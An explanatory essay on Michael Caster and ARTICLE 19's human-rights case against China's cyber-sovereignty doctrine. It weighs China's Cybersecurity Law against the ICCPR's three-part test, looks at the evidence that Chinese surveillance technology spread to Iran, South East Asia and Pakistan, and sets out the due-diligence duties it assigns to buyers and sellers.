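# Michael Caster's human-rights case against digital authoritarianism and the spread of surveillance technology

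## Michael Caster and the legal test he applies

Michael Caster is a human-rights researcher and advocate who heads the Global China Programme at ARTICLE 19, a London-based organisation that defends freedom of expression. (Written "Article 19", the name refers to the free-expression clause in the main human-rights texts.) He focuses on digital authoritarianism, above all China's version of it. The term means a state's use of digital technology, law and institutions to censor, watch and control people. He argues that international human-rights law should decide whether a surveillance or censorship system is acceptable, even when a government claims sovereignty over its own internet.

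According to the author's note to his 2026 article *What the Beijing-Tehran Digital Authoritarian Nexus Means for the Rest of Us*, Caster lived in China twice between 2008 and 2014 and worked with the underground human-rights movement there. He also co-founded Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights organisation that works on China. Tech Policy Press's undated biography, *Michael Caster*, lists earlier jobs at Civil Rights Defenders, the Minority Rights Group and the International Commission of Jurists. In 2024 he was still ARTICLE 19's Asia digital programme manager.

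Three ARTICLE 19 reports set out the argument. ARTICLE 19 (2024) issued *The Digital Silk Road* in its own name and takes sole responsibility for the text, though The Diplomat's *The Danger of China's Digital Silk Road* names Caster as lead author. *Cybersecurity with Chinese Characteristics* followed in 2025. Caster was also lead author of *Tightening the Net: China's Infrastructure of Oppression in Iran* (2026), which his signed article summarises.

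The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment. It covers submarine cables, mobile networks, satellites, cloud services, smart cities and cooperation on rules. Caster told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Understanding the Digital Silk Road*, that it has no uniform definition and is better understood as a patchwork of priorities and investments than as a single policy. He traces it to a 2014 Chinese ministry plan and a 2015 white paper.

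### The argument in outline

1. People have the same rights to expression, privacy and information wherever they live. Caster calls these rights "universal, indivisible, and interdependent regardless of jurisdictional boundaries".
2. China's model violates them. ARTICLE 19 argues that Chinese law makes companies and individuals do the state's censorship and surveillance. Cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it sees fit, supplies the justification.
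3. The model travels with the equipment. A government that buys a new network also needs new rules for it, Caster told Hendrix, and China's exchanges and agreements encourage it to adopt Chinese ones.
4. Buyers and sellers both remain responsible. In the same interview Caster said that states have obligations under human-rights law and companies have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. He rejects the excuse that if a democratic country's firm does not sell the tools, a Chinese one will.
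5. Democracies should therefore pay for connectivity on terms that respect rights, insist on open contracts and impact assessments, and keep civil society involved in writing the rules.

The remedies in that last step have changed over time. Writing in the Taipei Times (2019), Caster called for a global blacklist of all goods made in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs and other minorities en masse. The United States had just banned one Xinjiang firm's products over forced labour and blacklisted 28 Chinese entities, and he wanted other countries to go further. By 2024 he was mostly asking for due diligence, transparency and alternative funding, which apply to individual contracts rather than a whole region's trade. This looks like a change of emphasis, since he still urged Malaysia and Thailand in the 2024 report to drop Chinese partners that appear on sanctions lists. His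 2026 article has a wider scope, treating China, Russia and Iran as a bloc whose members learn from one another, whereas the 2024 report mostly followed China's dealings with four of its neighbours.

### The rights and the three-part test

The law comes mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty of 1966. Article 19 of the covenant protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information. Article 17 protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights proclaimed both rights in 1948, but it is not a treaty.

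The covenant dates from 1966, before messaging apps existed, so ARTICLE 19 relies on later UN texts to apply it to digital communication. In General Comment 34, adopted in 2011, the Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the covenant, interpreted Article 19 of the covenant as protecting every form of electronic and internet-based expression, along with the means of spreading it. The Human Rights Council, which is made up of governments, affirmed in 2018 that people's offline rights "must also be protected online". Neither text is binding in the way the covenant is. The general comment is more useful in a legal argument because it interprets words that states have already accepted.

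A restriction on freedom of expression must pass a three-part test. It must be set out in law, precisely enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. Its aim must be to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals, and no other aim qualifies. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which ARTICLE 19 takes to require a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the interest at stake, and the least intrusive means that would achieve the same result.

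Much depends on how broadly "national security" is defined. ARTICLE 19 accepts a restriction on this ground only if its genuine purpose and effect is to protect a country's existence or territorial integrity against the threat of force. Saving a government from embarrassment never qualifies. This demanding standard comes from expert documents, chiefly the Johannesburg Principles of 1995, and is not in the covenant. ARTICLE 19 helped convene the experts who drafted those principles. A government that accepts the covenant could reasonably say it never agreed to this definition.

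The privacy half of the test also needs interpretation, because Article 17 has no list of permitted aims and does not mention necessity. General Comment 16, the committee's reading of Article 17, says that legislation "must specify in detail the precise circumstances" in which officials may interfere. The other requirements come from a UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, who argued that privacy restrictions should face the same three-part test as restrictions on speech. Amnesty International's *The right to privacy under international law and mass surveillance* similarly treats surveillance as a violation unless it is strictly necessary and proportionate, and adds Amnesty's own view that indiscriminate mass surveillance can never be proportionate. Chatham House (2022), the London policy institute, takes the right to cover information that others can deduce about a person, including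 from metadata (the record of who contacted whom and when), so a state may interfere with privacy without reading any messages.

Anonymity connects the two rights. People who must identify themselves before they speak give up some privacy, and those with reason to fear the authorities may decide not to speak. ARTICLE 19 therefore calls anonymity critical to both rights and describes encryption as a fundamental feature that makes anonymity possible online.

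### Two articles of China's Cybersecurity Law

China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017. ARTICLE 19 calls it the backbone of the country's restrictive model and singles out provisions including a real-name rule and a duty to help the security agencies. The organisation explains the three-part test in one chapter and criticises the law in another. Applying the test to these provisions shows that, if they fail it, they do so for different reasons.

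Article 24 contains the real-name rule. In the translation by Stanford's DigiChina project, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the rule applies to companies that provide internet access, domain names, landline or mobile connections, publishing services or instant messaging. They must require "real identity information" from each user and refuse service to anyone who withholds it.

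The article does well on legality, and an objection that it is vague would fail. The text is public, it names the services it covers, and both the company and the user can tell what will happen if the user stays anonymous.

The aim is harder to judge, because Article 24 does not give one. Article 1 lists the purposes of the whole law, including cybersecurity, national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens. A government could defend name registration as a way to trace fraud or threats, which fits public order and the rights of others. But Article 1 also lists "cyberspace sovereignty", which is not a ground in the covenant. Article 12 adds to the doubt by forbidding people to use the internet to endanger "national honor" or to incite the overthrow of the socialist system. Article 24 does not distinguish between using real names to catch fraudsters, which is a legitimate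 aim, and using them to find people who have insulted the state, which is not.

The rule is hard to justify as necessary because it covers every user of the listed services, in advance and without suspicion. A less intrusive law could let a court order a company to identify a particular suspect, or demand names only where anonymity causes a specific harm. To pass the necessity test, the government would have to show that such methods cannot achieve its aim. It could point out that many other countries, including democracies, require identification for a SIM card. That weakens any suggestion that China is unique, but it does not show that registration is necessary, and Article 24 covers publishing and messaging as well as telephones.

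A better defence is that Article 24 requires users to identify themselves to the company but not to other users. Articles 40 to 44 also require operators to keep user information confidential, collect only what their service needs, obtain consent before passing it on, and delete it on request if they gathered it unlawfully. A fair application of the test has to count these safeguards, which protect users against careless companies and data thieves. Article 28 determines whether they also protect users against the state.

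Article 28 is a single sentence. It obliges network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies that are safeguarding national security and investigating crime in accordance with the law. Here the aim is the easy part, at least on paper, since both purposes fall within the covenant's list. (The worry about "national honor" applies here too, because what counts as a crime determines what the police may investigate.)

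Article 28 is weakest on legality because it does not define "support", which could mean handing over one subscriber's name, producing months of logs, decrypting messages or building a permanent connection for investigators. General Comment 16 requires the law to specify precise circumstances, and Article 28 specifies none. A defender could answer that "in accordance with the law" refers to other statutes, where the detail belongs, and that most countries oblige telecoms companies to assist the police in some way. That is a fair answer, and a complete assessment would have to include China's rules of criminal procedure. But the other statute that ARTICLE 19 cites adds to the problem. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work, in terms just as broad.

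Necessity and proportionality are then almost impossible to assess, because the duty has no defined limits. Article 28 does not require the agencies to show that they need the help, and it mentions no judge, time limit or notice to the person affected. Article 30 says that departments may use information they obtain while performing cybersecurity duties only for cybersecurity, and Article 45 requires officials to keep personal information confidential. Neither safeguard clearly restricts what the police may request for a criminal or national-security case, which is what Article 28 covers.

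Article 21 requires operators to keep certain network logs for at least six months. Article 24 ties accounts to real names, and Article 28 requires companies to help the security agencies. Together, these provisions may make it easy for the police to find someone who posts under a pseudonym, even if readers don't know who that person is.

ARTICLE 19 overstates the position when it writes that China subjects encryption and circumvention tools to "near total criminalisation". Article 21 of this same law lists encryption among the measures that operators must adopt to protect data. The charge makes more sense if it concerns encryption that keeps out the state rather than thieves. Article 28 leaves open whether companies must decrypt data when the police ask.

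These provisions now have new numbers. China's legislature amended the law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, its first change according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, shows two new articles near the front, one on the leadership of the Communist Party and one on artificial intelligence. These move the real-name rule to Article 26 and the duty to assist to Article 30. The English wording differs slightly from DigiChina's, but the substance of both provisions is the same. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) likewise found that the amendments left operators' obligations unaltered, while specifying penalties and extending enforcement abroad. Under Article 64, an operator that serves unidentified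 users now faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,400 to $74,000) if it refuses to correct this or the case is serious, and the authorities may also close its website or revoke its licence.

None of this makes the law pass the test. If anything, the new article on the Party makes the law's aims harder to defend, because it puts cybersecurity work under the leadership of the organisation that critics are most likely to offend.

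### Whom the treaty binds

All of this assumes that the covenant is the right standard, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. On the usual account, China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Malaysia, one of the four countries in the 2024 report, has not joined at all. If so, the analysis of Articles 24 and 28 shows that Chinese law falls short of an international standard, but not that China has broken a treaty obligation. The difference matters because Caster argues that law should overrule sovereignty.

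Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose. This duty is limited, and it would be hard to derive a ban on real-name registration from it. The Universal Declaration is broader. It covers both privacy and expression, and the Human Rights Council uses it as one basis for the periodic review of every UN member, including China and Malaysia. Some lawyers argue that parts of the Declaration now bind all states as customary law, but that is among the harder cases to make for its clauses on privacy and expression. In practice, Caster can use the Declaration as a public standard for criticising Beijing, but it has no treaty body that could rule on a breach.

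His case is stronger against the states that import the model. A government that has ratified the covenant is responsible for its own laws, wherever the idea or equipment came from. ARTICLE 19 objects, for example, that Thailand's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lets officials copy data and seize devices without a court order on loosely defined national-security grounds. If Thailand is bound by the covenant, that objection stands whether or not Chinese advisers helped draft the law. The legal claim against an importing state is easier to prove than the political claim that China exported the problem. The wording of the report's recommendations may reflect whether the covenant binds each state. They refer to Cambodia's and Thailand's "obligations" under human-rights law, but to Malaysia's "commitments".

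Companies are covered by a separate standard, the UN Guiding Principles, under which they should respect human rights wherever they operate, even if the host country has not ratified the relevant treaty. ARTICLE 19 concedes that the principles are voluntary.

Even ratification would not end the dispute, because the covenant allows some restrictions on speech and privacy for national security and public order, and China's government can defend the real-name rule on those grounds. The two sides would still disagree about necessity and proportionality, including whether investigators need everyone's name in advance and what limits apply when they ask a company for help. General Comment 34 requires the state to identify the specific threat and show why this restriction is needed to meet it. A state that has ratified the covenant can expect the Human Rights Committee to press for that explanation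 when it reviews the country's record, but a state that has only signed does not have to give one.

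## Why he rejects cyber sovereignty, and the evidence that it spreads

Cyber sovereignty holds that outsiders have no right to ask a government to justify its restrictions, even if that government has joined the covenant. Caster rejects the doctrine for that reason. He also argues that it spreads along with Chinese equipment, a causal claim that is much harder to establish than his legal one.

### The doctrine in China's own documents

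Caster dates the doctrine of cyber sovereignty from June 2010, when China's cabinet published a white paper on the internet. Much of the security chapter, as printed in Xinhua's *White paper on the Internet in China* (2010), is about hackers, viruses and fraud, but it also makes the larger claim that within Chinese territory "the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty", and that others should respect that sovereignty. Foreigners may use the internet in China if they obey Chinese law, which bans content that damages "state honor and interests", spreads rumours or jeopardises the state's religious policy. CECC's *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected* (2010), from a US government commission that monitors China, reports the paper's claims that the state guarantees free speech online and that its regulation is "consistent with international practices".

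In the 2010 paper, China mostly asked other countries to leave its internet alone. It later proposed the same rule for all countries. According to ARTICLE 19 (2025), China put sovereignty first among five principles for cooperation at a 2012 conference in Budapest. SIIS, a foreign-policy institute in Shanghai, recounts that in 2015 Xi Jinping again put it first among four principles for reforming internet governance. In December 2016 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a security strategy. China Daily's *China announces cybersecurity strategy* (2016) quotes the strategy's central line, that cyberspace sovereignty "is an important part of state sovereignty".

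In 2017, the foreign ministry and the regulator issued a strategy for use abroad. The *International strategy of cooperation on cyberspace* (China Daily, 2017) lists sovereignty second among its principles, after peace, and says countries should not pursue "cyber hegemony" or interfere in one another's affairs. A 2022 white paper called cyber sovereignty a "natural extension" of national sovereignty. The passage that ARTICLE 19 quotes says all countries may choose their own governance models and make internet laws "according to their own national conditions".

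These texts conflate two claims. The first is that a state has jurisdiction over the cables, companies and users on its territory, which hardly anyone disputes. A UN group of government experts that included China, Russia and the United States agreed in 2013 that sovereignty covers information infrastructure on a state's territory, and added that security measures must be accompanied by respect for human rights. The second, stronger claim is that nobody else may judge how a government uses its jurisdiction. Caster writes that the doctrine effectively gives states "carte blanche" over online expression, a criticism that applies only to the second claim.

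### What its defenders say

*A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty* (2017), by Hao Yeli, a retired major general in China's army, is one of the fuller defences of the idea in English. She divides cyberspace into three layers. The bottom layer consists of cables and protocols, where she thinks states should accept common standards and give up some control. The middle layer consists of platforms and everyday applications, where she would let each state balance freedom and order to suit local conditions. The top layer contains the political system, law and ideology, where she treats sovereignty as beyond challenge.

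The other arguments for cyber sovereignty come from the official texts. Non-interference is a basic rule of relations between states, and on this view it should also apply online. A poor country with no large technology companies should have the same say as a rich one. No single power should dominate the network, and every government has a duty to protect its people from crime and disorder.

The complaint about dominance has merit. American companies provide much of the world's cloud storage, software and social media, and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed how US intelligence agencies exploited that position. ARTICLE 19 itself acknowledges that cyber sovereignty is gaining support in the Global South, among countries that want an alternative to American technological dominance.

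### Three objections

Caster first objects that rights are universal and apply across borders. Non-interference is a poor answer to this, because human-rights treaties exist to regulate how a state treats people on its own territory, and a state exercises its sovereignty when it joins one. The argument that states are equal doesn't help much either, because it concerns who should write international rules. A blogger imprisoned for insulting the government gains nothing from her country's equal standing with the United States. Resistance to American dominance could justify domestic data centres or a preference for local suppliers, but not a ban on rumours.

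His second objection is that national control splits the internet into parts that no longer exchange information freely. He gives the example of Xinjiang, where the authorities imposed a ten-month blackout after the unrest of July 2009. General access resumed in May 2010, but many foreign sites, including Facebook, remained unavailable.

Hao's layers partly answer the objection about fragmentation, since countries can filter content and still share the protocols that connect their networks. China's networks do use the same basic protocols as everyone else's, but that is little help to a user who cannot open a foreign newspaper. China's foreign ministry declared its opposition to fragmentation in 2023, and ARTICLE 19 answers that the country's own doctrine encourages the national rules that cause it. But fragmentation is a weak objection by itself, because any country with its own privacy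 or gambling law makes the internet a little less uniform, and few people mind. It becomes serious when it cuts people off from information they have a right to receive, so this second objection depends largely on the first.

The third concerns the meaning of security. In the narrow sense, cybersecurity means protecting computers and data from intruders. ARTICLE 19 argues that China has stretched the term to cover the entire online information space, so that a cybersecurity law becomes a way to control speech. The 2010 white paper supports this reading. Its chapter on "Internet security" lists rumours and insults to state honour alongside viruses, and makes the free flow of information conditional on its "safe flow".

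The defenders can point to a real crime problem. According to Xinhua's text, police dealt with 142 computer-crime cases in 1998 and 48,000 in 2009. Those figures justify laws against hacking and fraud, but not laws about heresy or state honour. The duty to keep order is therefore a good defence of half the chapter, but Caster objects to the other half.

### Whether European "digital sovereignty" is the same thing

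Caster has remarked that democracies now use similar language, and the terms are confusing. ARTICLE 19's 2024 report mostly calls the Chinese doctrine "digital sovereignty", the phrase European politicians use for their own policies, while the 2025 report mostly uses "cyber sovereignty". The 2024 report urges everyone to resist concepts of digital sovereignty "that promote internet fragmentation and relativism". The most natural reading is that versions that do neither may be acceptable.

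European governments generally use the term for reducing their dependence on foreign technology and making foreign companies obey European law. They do not claim immunity from outside judgment. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive requiring telecoms companies to keep everyone's communications records, because it interfered too much with privacy. Nearly all European states also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, whereas China's doctrine has no equivalent of either court.

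The practices can still overlap. In 2022 EU governments banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik across the bloc, and an EU court upheld the ban on RT's French channel. Supporters call this a proportionate response to war propaganda, but a government that blocks foreign media for its own reasons will cite it as a precedent. Such restrictions are better judged by whether someone independent can review them under the three-part test, which a European measure could also fail.

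### Iran

Caster's second claim, that equipment and rules spread together, needs more evidence than a Chinese sale followed by a repressive law. A Chinese company may supply a government with equipment or training. A government may imitate a Chinese law it admires, with or without help from Beijing. Or it may want control for its own reasons and buy from whoever will sell. All three can lead to the same firewall, but China has a causal role only in the first two.

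Caster has written more about Iran than about any other case. In 2010 the Chinese equipment maker ZTE signed a $130 million contract with the Telecommunications Company of Iran for a nationwide monitoring system. The system could perform deep packet inspection, which examines the content of internet traffic as well as its destination. Huawei sought similar deals with MobinNet, then Iran's only nationwide wireless broadband provider. In 2010 Iran also took its first serious steps towards the National Information Network, a domestic internet that the state can filter, monitor and separate from the rest of the world. China's white paper also appeared in 2010, which Caster calls a pivotal year.

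The ZTE contract is solid evidence of supply, but the shared date is weaker evidence. Caster acknowledges that Iranian officials were talking about a national or "halal" internet a few years earlier. Mass protests had followed Iran's disputed election in 2009, and ARTICLE 19's *Tightening the net* (2024) observes that the state tightens its control of the internet after every national uprising. The government therefore had reason to want a filter even without a Chinese white paper. American sanctions probably also helped the national internet by pushing foreign companies to withdraw services from Iranians, which made domestic services more attractive. ARTICLE 19 (2020) has a section on the sanctions in its chapter on the network.

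Caster also sees a parallel between the two countries' regulators. Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, set up the Supreme Council of Cyberspace in 2012, partly to oversee the national network, and its powers have grown much like those of China's regulator. Iran is unlikely to have simply copied China, because China's regulator began in 2011 as a new information office and acquired its present authority only from 2014, after the Iranian council was set up. Iran may have borrowed later, since members of the council have openly praised China's model. Caster says there is little public information about direct dealings between the two bodies.

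Caster also discusses Iran's move to BeiDou, China's counterpart to the American GPS satellite navigation system. Iran signed a memorandum on BeiDou technology in 2015, gained access to its military-grade signals in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would fully replace GPS with BeiDou. Caster admits that the connection with censorship is less obvious in this case. There may be an indirect one, because satellite-internet terminals rely on GPS, and a country that has stopped using GPS can jam it with less disruption to its own systems. But Iran also has an obvious military reason to abandon a system that the United States controls.

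Protests spread across Iran in late December 2025. The authorities began interfering with networks nationwide on 8 January 2026 and had broadly disrupted internet, phone and mobile services by 11 January, according to Iran International's *China’s digital playbook helps shape Iran’s online repression* (2026). The disruption extended to Starlink, the satellite service that many people had hoped would bypass a shutdown. Caster concedes that China's direct role in this episode "is not known", and that a Russian-origin electronic-warfare system is the most likely cause of the Starlink failures. When an interviewer pressed him on the national network in RFE/RL's *Chinese Tech Offers Blueprint For Iran's Digital Crackdown, New Report Says*, he replied that the relationship was "opaque by design" and that there was "no smoking gun, per se".

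Iran imposed another internet blackout when war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February. In May, with the blackout in its third month, Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, said that Iran had imported Chinese hardware to throttle the internet permanently while giving selected users monitored access. RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* reports his remarks, along with his rejection of the government's main reasons for the shutdown. A council member's account of the equipment's purpose is better evidence than a resemblance between two agencies, but it is evidence of supply and is little guide to whose rules Iran was following.

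Other Iranians doubt that their country can copy China's system. Ehsan Chitsaz, the deputy communications minister, called it "in no way feasible", because the Chinese system depends on more than a billion people and a vast domestic market. Mojtahedi (2026), in *Could Iran be building a Chinese-style internet system?*, quotes the security researcher Amin Sabeti, who said that Iran "imports the technology" without owning it and lacks good domestic substitutes for services such as Gmail. He did not expect a permanent blackout. Habibinia (2026), in *Iran*, reported that by late June the government had reopened the internet under tighter conditions and closer monitoring.

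### Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia

The evidence is thinner in South East Asia, as ARTICLE 19 often admits. Thailand's military government approved a plan for a single internet gateway in August 2015, a little over a year after its coup, and dropped it that October amid widespread opposition. A minister raised the idea again in 2022. Thailand seems at least to have wanted to imitate China, and Chinese companies built much of its 5G network. But ARTICLE 19 writes that Thailand's turn away from democracy began before the Digital Silk Road, and that its 2019 Cybersecurity Act is "not necessarily modelled on China's law". Thailand also appears to look for surveillance technology in several countries, since it has bought Pegasus, an Israeli company's spyware, and met a Russian facial-recognition firm.

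Secrecy makes the Thai case harder to judge. In July 2022 Thai ministries reportedly signed a cybersecurity agreement with China's internet regulator, and the official gazette announced it. When ARTICLE 19 asked about the agreement through an intermediary, the foreign ministry denied that it existed. The denial is a good reason to be suspicious and to demand disclosure, but it doesn't show what the agreement contained.

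Malaysia's parliament passed a cybersecurity bill in April 2024 that treats communications as critical infrastructure, requires licences for a broad range of activities and gives officials powers of search and seizure without judicial review. ARTICLE 19 says there does not appear to have been "any direct link" with China during the drafting, but that Malaysia's approach increasingly resembles China's. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 is a nearer model, since it already licensed some security providers and counted media among its essential services.

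Malaysia complicates Caster's premise in another way, because its government could restrict speech without Chinese 5G. The country's state-owned 5G agency chose the Swedish company Ericsson over Huawei and ZTE in 2021, and the government did not open the way for a second network, by Huawei, until 2023. The law that ARTICLE 19 considers one of the greatest threats to expression there dates from 1998, and investigators opened 444 cases under one section of it between 2020 and January 2023.

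The evidence that China promotes its rules is more direct in Indonesia. In 2021 Indonesia's cyber agency signed an agreement with China's regulator that, according to ARTICLE 19, upheld the principles of cyber sovereignty. ARTICLE 19 also treats Indonesia's 2022 data-protection law as a sign of Chinese influence, though it concedes that the law follows a global trend and responds partly to worries about foreign technology companies, including Chinese ones. The law limits Chinese companies' access to data, so if it counts as evidence of Chinese influence, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against it.

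### Pakistan and the Geedge files

ARTICLE 19's 2025 report states that Pakistani laws such as the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act "borrow heavily" from China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law. As written, the claim is wrong, because the Pakistani act came first. Pakistan's parliament passed it in August 2016, the year the report itself gives, while China's legislature adopted its law that November and brought it into force in June 2017. Pakistan could in theory have used the draft China published in July 2015, but the Pakistani bill was already before parliament by then.

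The similarities that the report lists are also weak evidence of borrowing. Pakistan's act makes service providers keep data for at least a year, while China's law requires them to keep certain logs for six months, and many other countries require some data retention. The report also compares the act's protection of the "security or defense of Pakistan" with China's ban on endangering national security, but Pakistan's phrase comes from the free-speech clause of its 1973 constitution. Later measures are more plausible examples of borrowing, including a 2024 plan to permit only approved virtual private networks (tools that hide a user's traffic from the local network) and the January 2025 amendments, which widened the act's rules on "false information".

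The evidence that China supplied Pakistan's equipment is much stronger. In September 2025 a group of journalists and researchers published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's national filtering system. The files identified Pakistan, Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan as customers for systems that monitor traffic and block tools for evading censorship. They included records of technical work for those customers, which show the connection directly, without inference from similar laws. The researchers did not identify Iran as a customer.

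But Amnesty International, which took part in the investigation, found that the Geedge system replaced an earlier system in Pakistan that used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Pakistan wanted a national filter before it had a Chinese one, and a company from a democracy helped provide the earlier one.

Sheena Chestnut Greitens, in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), stressed the importance of local demand, including governments' wish to reduce crime. Iginio Gagliardone compared African countries in *China, Africa, and the Future of the Internet* (2019) and found that Chinese finance and equipment served both Ethiopia's tightly controlled network and Kenya's much more open one. This contrast suggests that importing the equipment does not make a country adopt China's internet rules. ARTICLE 19 itself wrote in a 2024 report that China leaves the "actual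 adoption" of repressive tools to governments.

Caster's reply fits this evidence better than his original premise. He told RFE/RL that states like Iran "don't need encouragement to be authoritarian", but that where a repressive state is weak, activists survive in the gaps it cannot monitor, and Chinese technology helps close those gaps. On this view, China gives governments that already want to repress people more capacity to do so. The ZTE contract and the Geedge files both support this, and it is serious regardless of who drafted which law. It is much less certain that China also exports its rules.

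The spread of cyber sovereignty may also become harder to trace. Amir Rashidi, a digital-rights specialist at the Miaan Group, told RFE/RL that Iran has built a simpler system than China's by adding restrictions to its existing network. He said other governments could copy that cheaply without rebuilding their networks.

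## What he asks of democracies and technology companies

Caster makes demands of both the governments that buy technology and the countries and companies that sell it, because Chinese technology can strengthen a repressive government no matter who writes that government's laws. Most of his demands come from ARTICLE 19's 2024 and 2025 reports, but he has defended many of them under his own name.

### Restraint by democracies

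The 2024 report asks democracies to guarantee that they will not adopt China-style internet laws. A government that criticises Beijing for controlling the internet in the name of security loses credibility if it does the same.

The United States soon tested this principle with an April 2024 law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. In its newsletter *Inside Expression* (2024), ARTICLE 19 called the worries about TikTok's data and censorship well founded but opposed the law because it used national security to justify control of the internet and did nothing about American platforms. The newsletter recommended a blog post in which Caster and his colleague Chantal Joris proposed an approach based on human rights. The law was the first federal statute that could remove a major social-media platform from the American market, according to Wang and Lee's *The Exception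 That Persists* (2026). A majority-American joint venture eventually took over TikTok's US operations, so users kept the app, but the government had shown that it could force a platform to change owners.

ARTICLE 19 also asks democracies and their companies not to sell infrastructure or dual-use technology (products with both harmless and harmful uses) to any government where the risk of censorship or surveillance is high. The usual excuse for such sales is "if not us, then China". Caster told Hendrix that he once heard it from a senior official at a democratic country's embassy in Cambodia, who was promoting a company from that country to help build the National Internet Gateway. Cambodia plans to route all its internet traffic through the gateway under government control. Caster named neither the country nor the company, so the story is hard to check. He countered the excuse by saying that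 China had relied heavily on the American company Cisco to build its Great Firewall before it had strong technology companies of its own. Cisco has long denied tailoring its equipment for censorship.

The official may have been right about what would happen otherwise. In Pakistan, a Chinese system did replace one that used Canadian equipment, so a Western refusal won't always stop a project. A Western seller might insist on safeguards, but it is hard to think of any that would make a national censorship gateway acceptable. A company is also responsible for what it knowingly supplies, even if another would have supplied it instead. Avoiding complicity is therefore a stronger reason to refuse than the hope of preventing the gateway from being built.

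### Disclosure by the governments that buy

ARTICLE 19 asks Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand to publish their digital agreements with China and to consider putting them in a national database. It also wants independent human rights impact assessments, from procurement through deployment, to study how each project is likely to affect people's rights. Journalists and members of parliament cannot object to the terms of a contract they have never seen, and an assessment done after installation can do little except recommend changes.

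Catherine Tai of the Center for International Private Enterprise, who joined Caster in the Hendrix interview, gave an example of what public scrutiny can achieve. A plan for Huawei to supply about 4,000 cameras for metropolitan Manila stalled after Filipino citizens, journalists and agencies objected. But China Telecom kept its stake in DITO, the country's third large telecoms operator, even though the armed forces had identified a security threat.

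### The UN Guiding Principles

ARTICLE 19 bases its demands on companies on the UN Guiding Principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles have three pillars:

1. States must protect people from abuses by businesses, which includes investigating abuses and punishing those responsible. They should take extra care with companies that they own or support, and oversee those they hire for services that may affect rights.
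2. Companies must respect human rights. They do this through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for their effects on people. An impact assessment is one part of that process.
3. Victims must have access to an effective remedy.

A company's duties depend on how it is involved in the harm. If it causes or contributes to harm, it should stop and help remedy it. If a business partner causes the harm and the company is linked to it only through its products or services, the company should use whatever influence it has over that partner and consider ending the relationship if this fails.

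Under the principles, companies should also make more thorough checks where the risks are greater. Heightened due diligence was first meant for armed conflict, where a company must examine both whether it mistreats anyone and how its presence affects the fighting. ARTICLE 19 proposes extending it to companies that work in, or with support from, authoritarian states where gross abuses are widespread or systematic. By analogy, a telecoms supplier would have to assess how much its equipment adds to the government's power to repress people.

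Governments will dispute who counts as authoritarian. But the proposal also covers technology that was built on gross abuses or helps to continue them, wherever the customer is. This second condition is more useful because it depends on the product's history and use rather than the buyer's political system.

A September report by ARTICLE 19 (2024) on China, Vietnam and Myanmar set out detailed duties for companies already operating in such countries. Companies should assess each government request individually, challenge its legality where appropriate, and publish transparency reports, ideally every month. They should also disclose the licences and conditions they accept in return for market access. Where local law makes full compliance impossible, they should still respect rights as far as they can.

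Caster was more pessimistic about China when writing under his own name. In *Big tech needs a reset on Chinese censorship*, Caster (2021) argued that doing business there forces companies to abandon their human-rights commitments. If he is right, companies that do honest due diligence will sometimes conclude that they should leave.

### The Yitu cameras in Malaysia

In 2018 Auxiliary Force, a Malaysian security company with its own auxiliary police officers, announced that it had equipped them with body cameras using facial recognition from Yitu, a Chinese artificial-intelligence company. ARTICLE 19 wrote in 2024 that the project had "not been fully rolled out", but the New Straits Times reported that officers had been using the cameras since February 2018. Li explained in *Malaysian police wear Chinese start-up's AI camera to identify suspected criminals* that officers could at first only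 search recorded footage for people of interest, and that the company hoped to add instant alerts later.

*Face forward* (Azmi, 2018) reports that a local company, Build Technology Converge, installed the system of 67 cameras and the national police supplied the database of faces. The system cost around 250,000 ringgit (roughly $64,000 at the time), but the dealer or vendor absorbed most of that. Possible sites included a school, several mosques and the headquarters of the Malaysian Indian Congress, a political party.

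Under the Guiding Principles, the buyer would have started by asking who was in the database. "Persons of interest" could mean people wanted for robbery, but Malaysian investigators also open cases over online speech. Auxiliary Force and the police would have had to show that facial recognition was necessary and proportionate at each site, and to reject any site where they could not. Cameras at the mosques and the party headquarters are the hardest to defend because they can reveal a person's religion or politics. Before deploying the system, the buyer should have published the impact assessment and the contract, including who was paying and how long it would keep footage. Malaysia's data-protection act exempts the federal and state governments, so people in a police database had little other protection.

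Yitu would have had to ask the same questions about the database and the sites. It should also have published accuracy tests for Malaysia's different ethnic groups. Its regional business director assured Azmi that sunglasses or a new moustache would not fool the system, but the article gives no rate for false matches, which matter more to an innocent passer-by. Yitu could have refused to provide instant alerts until an independent body supervised their use. It planned to keep updating the algorithm, so it would have kept some influence after the sale.

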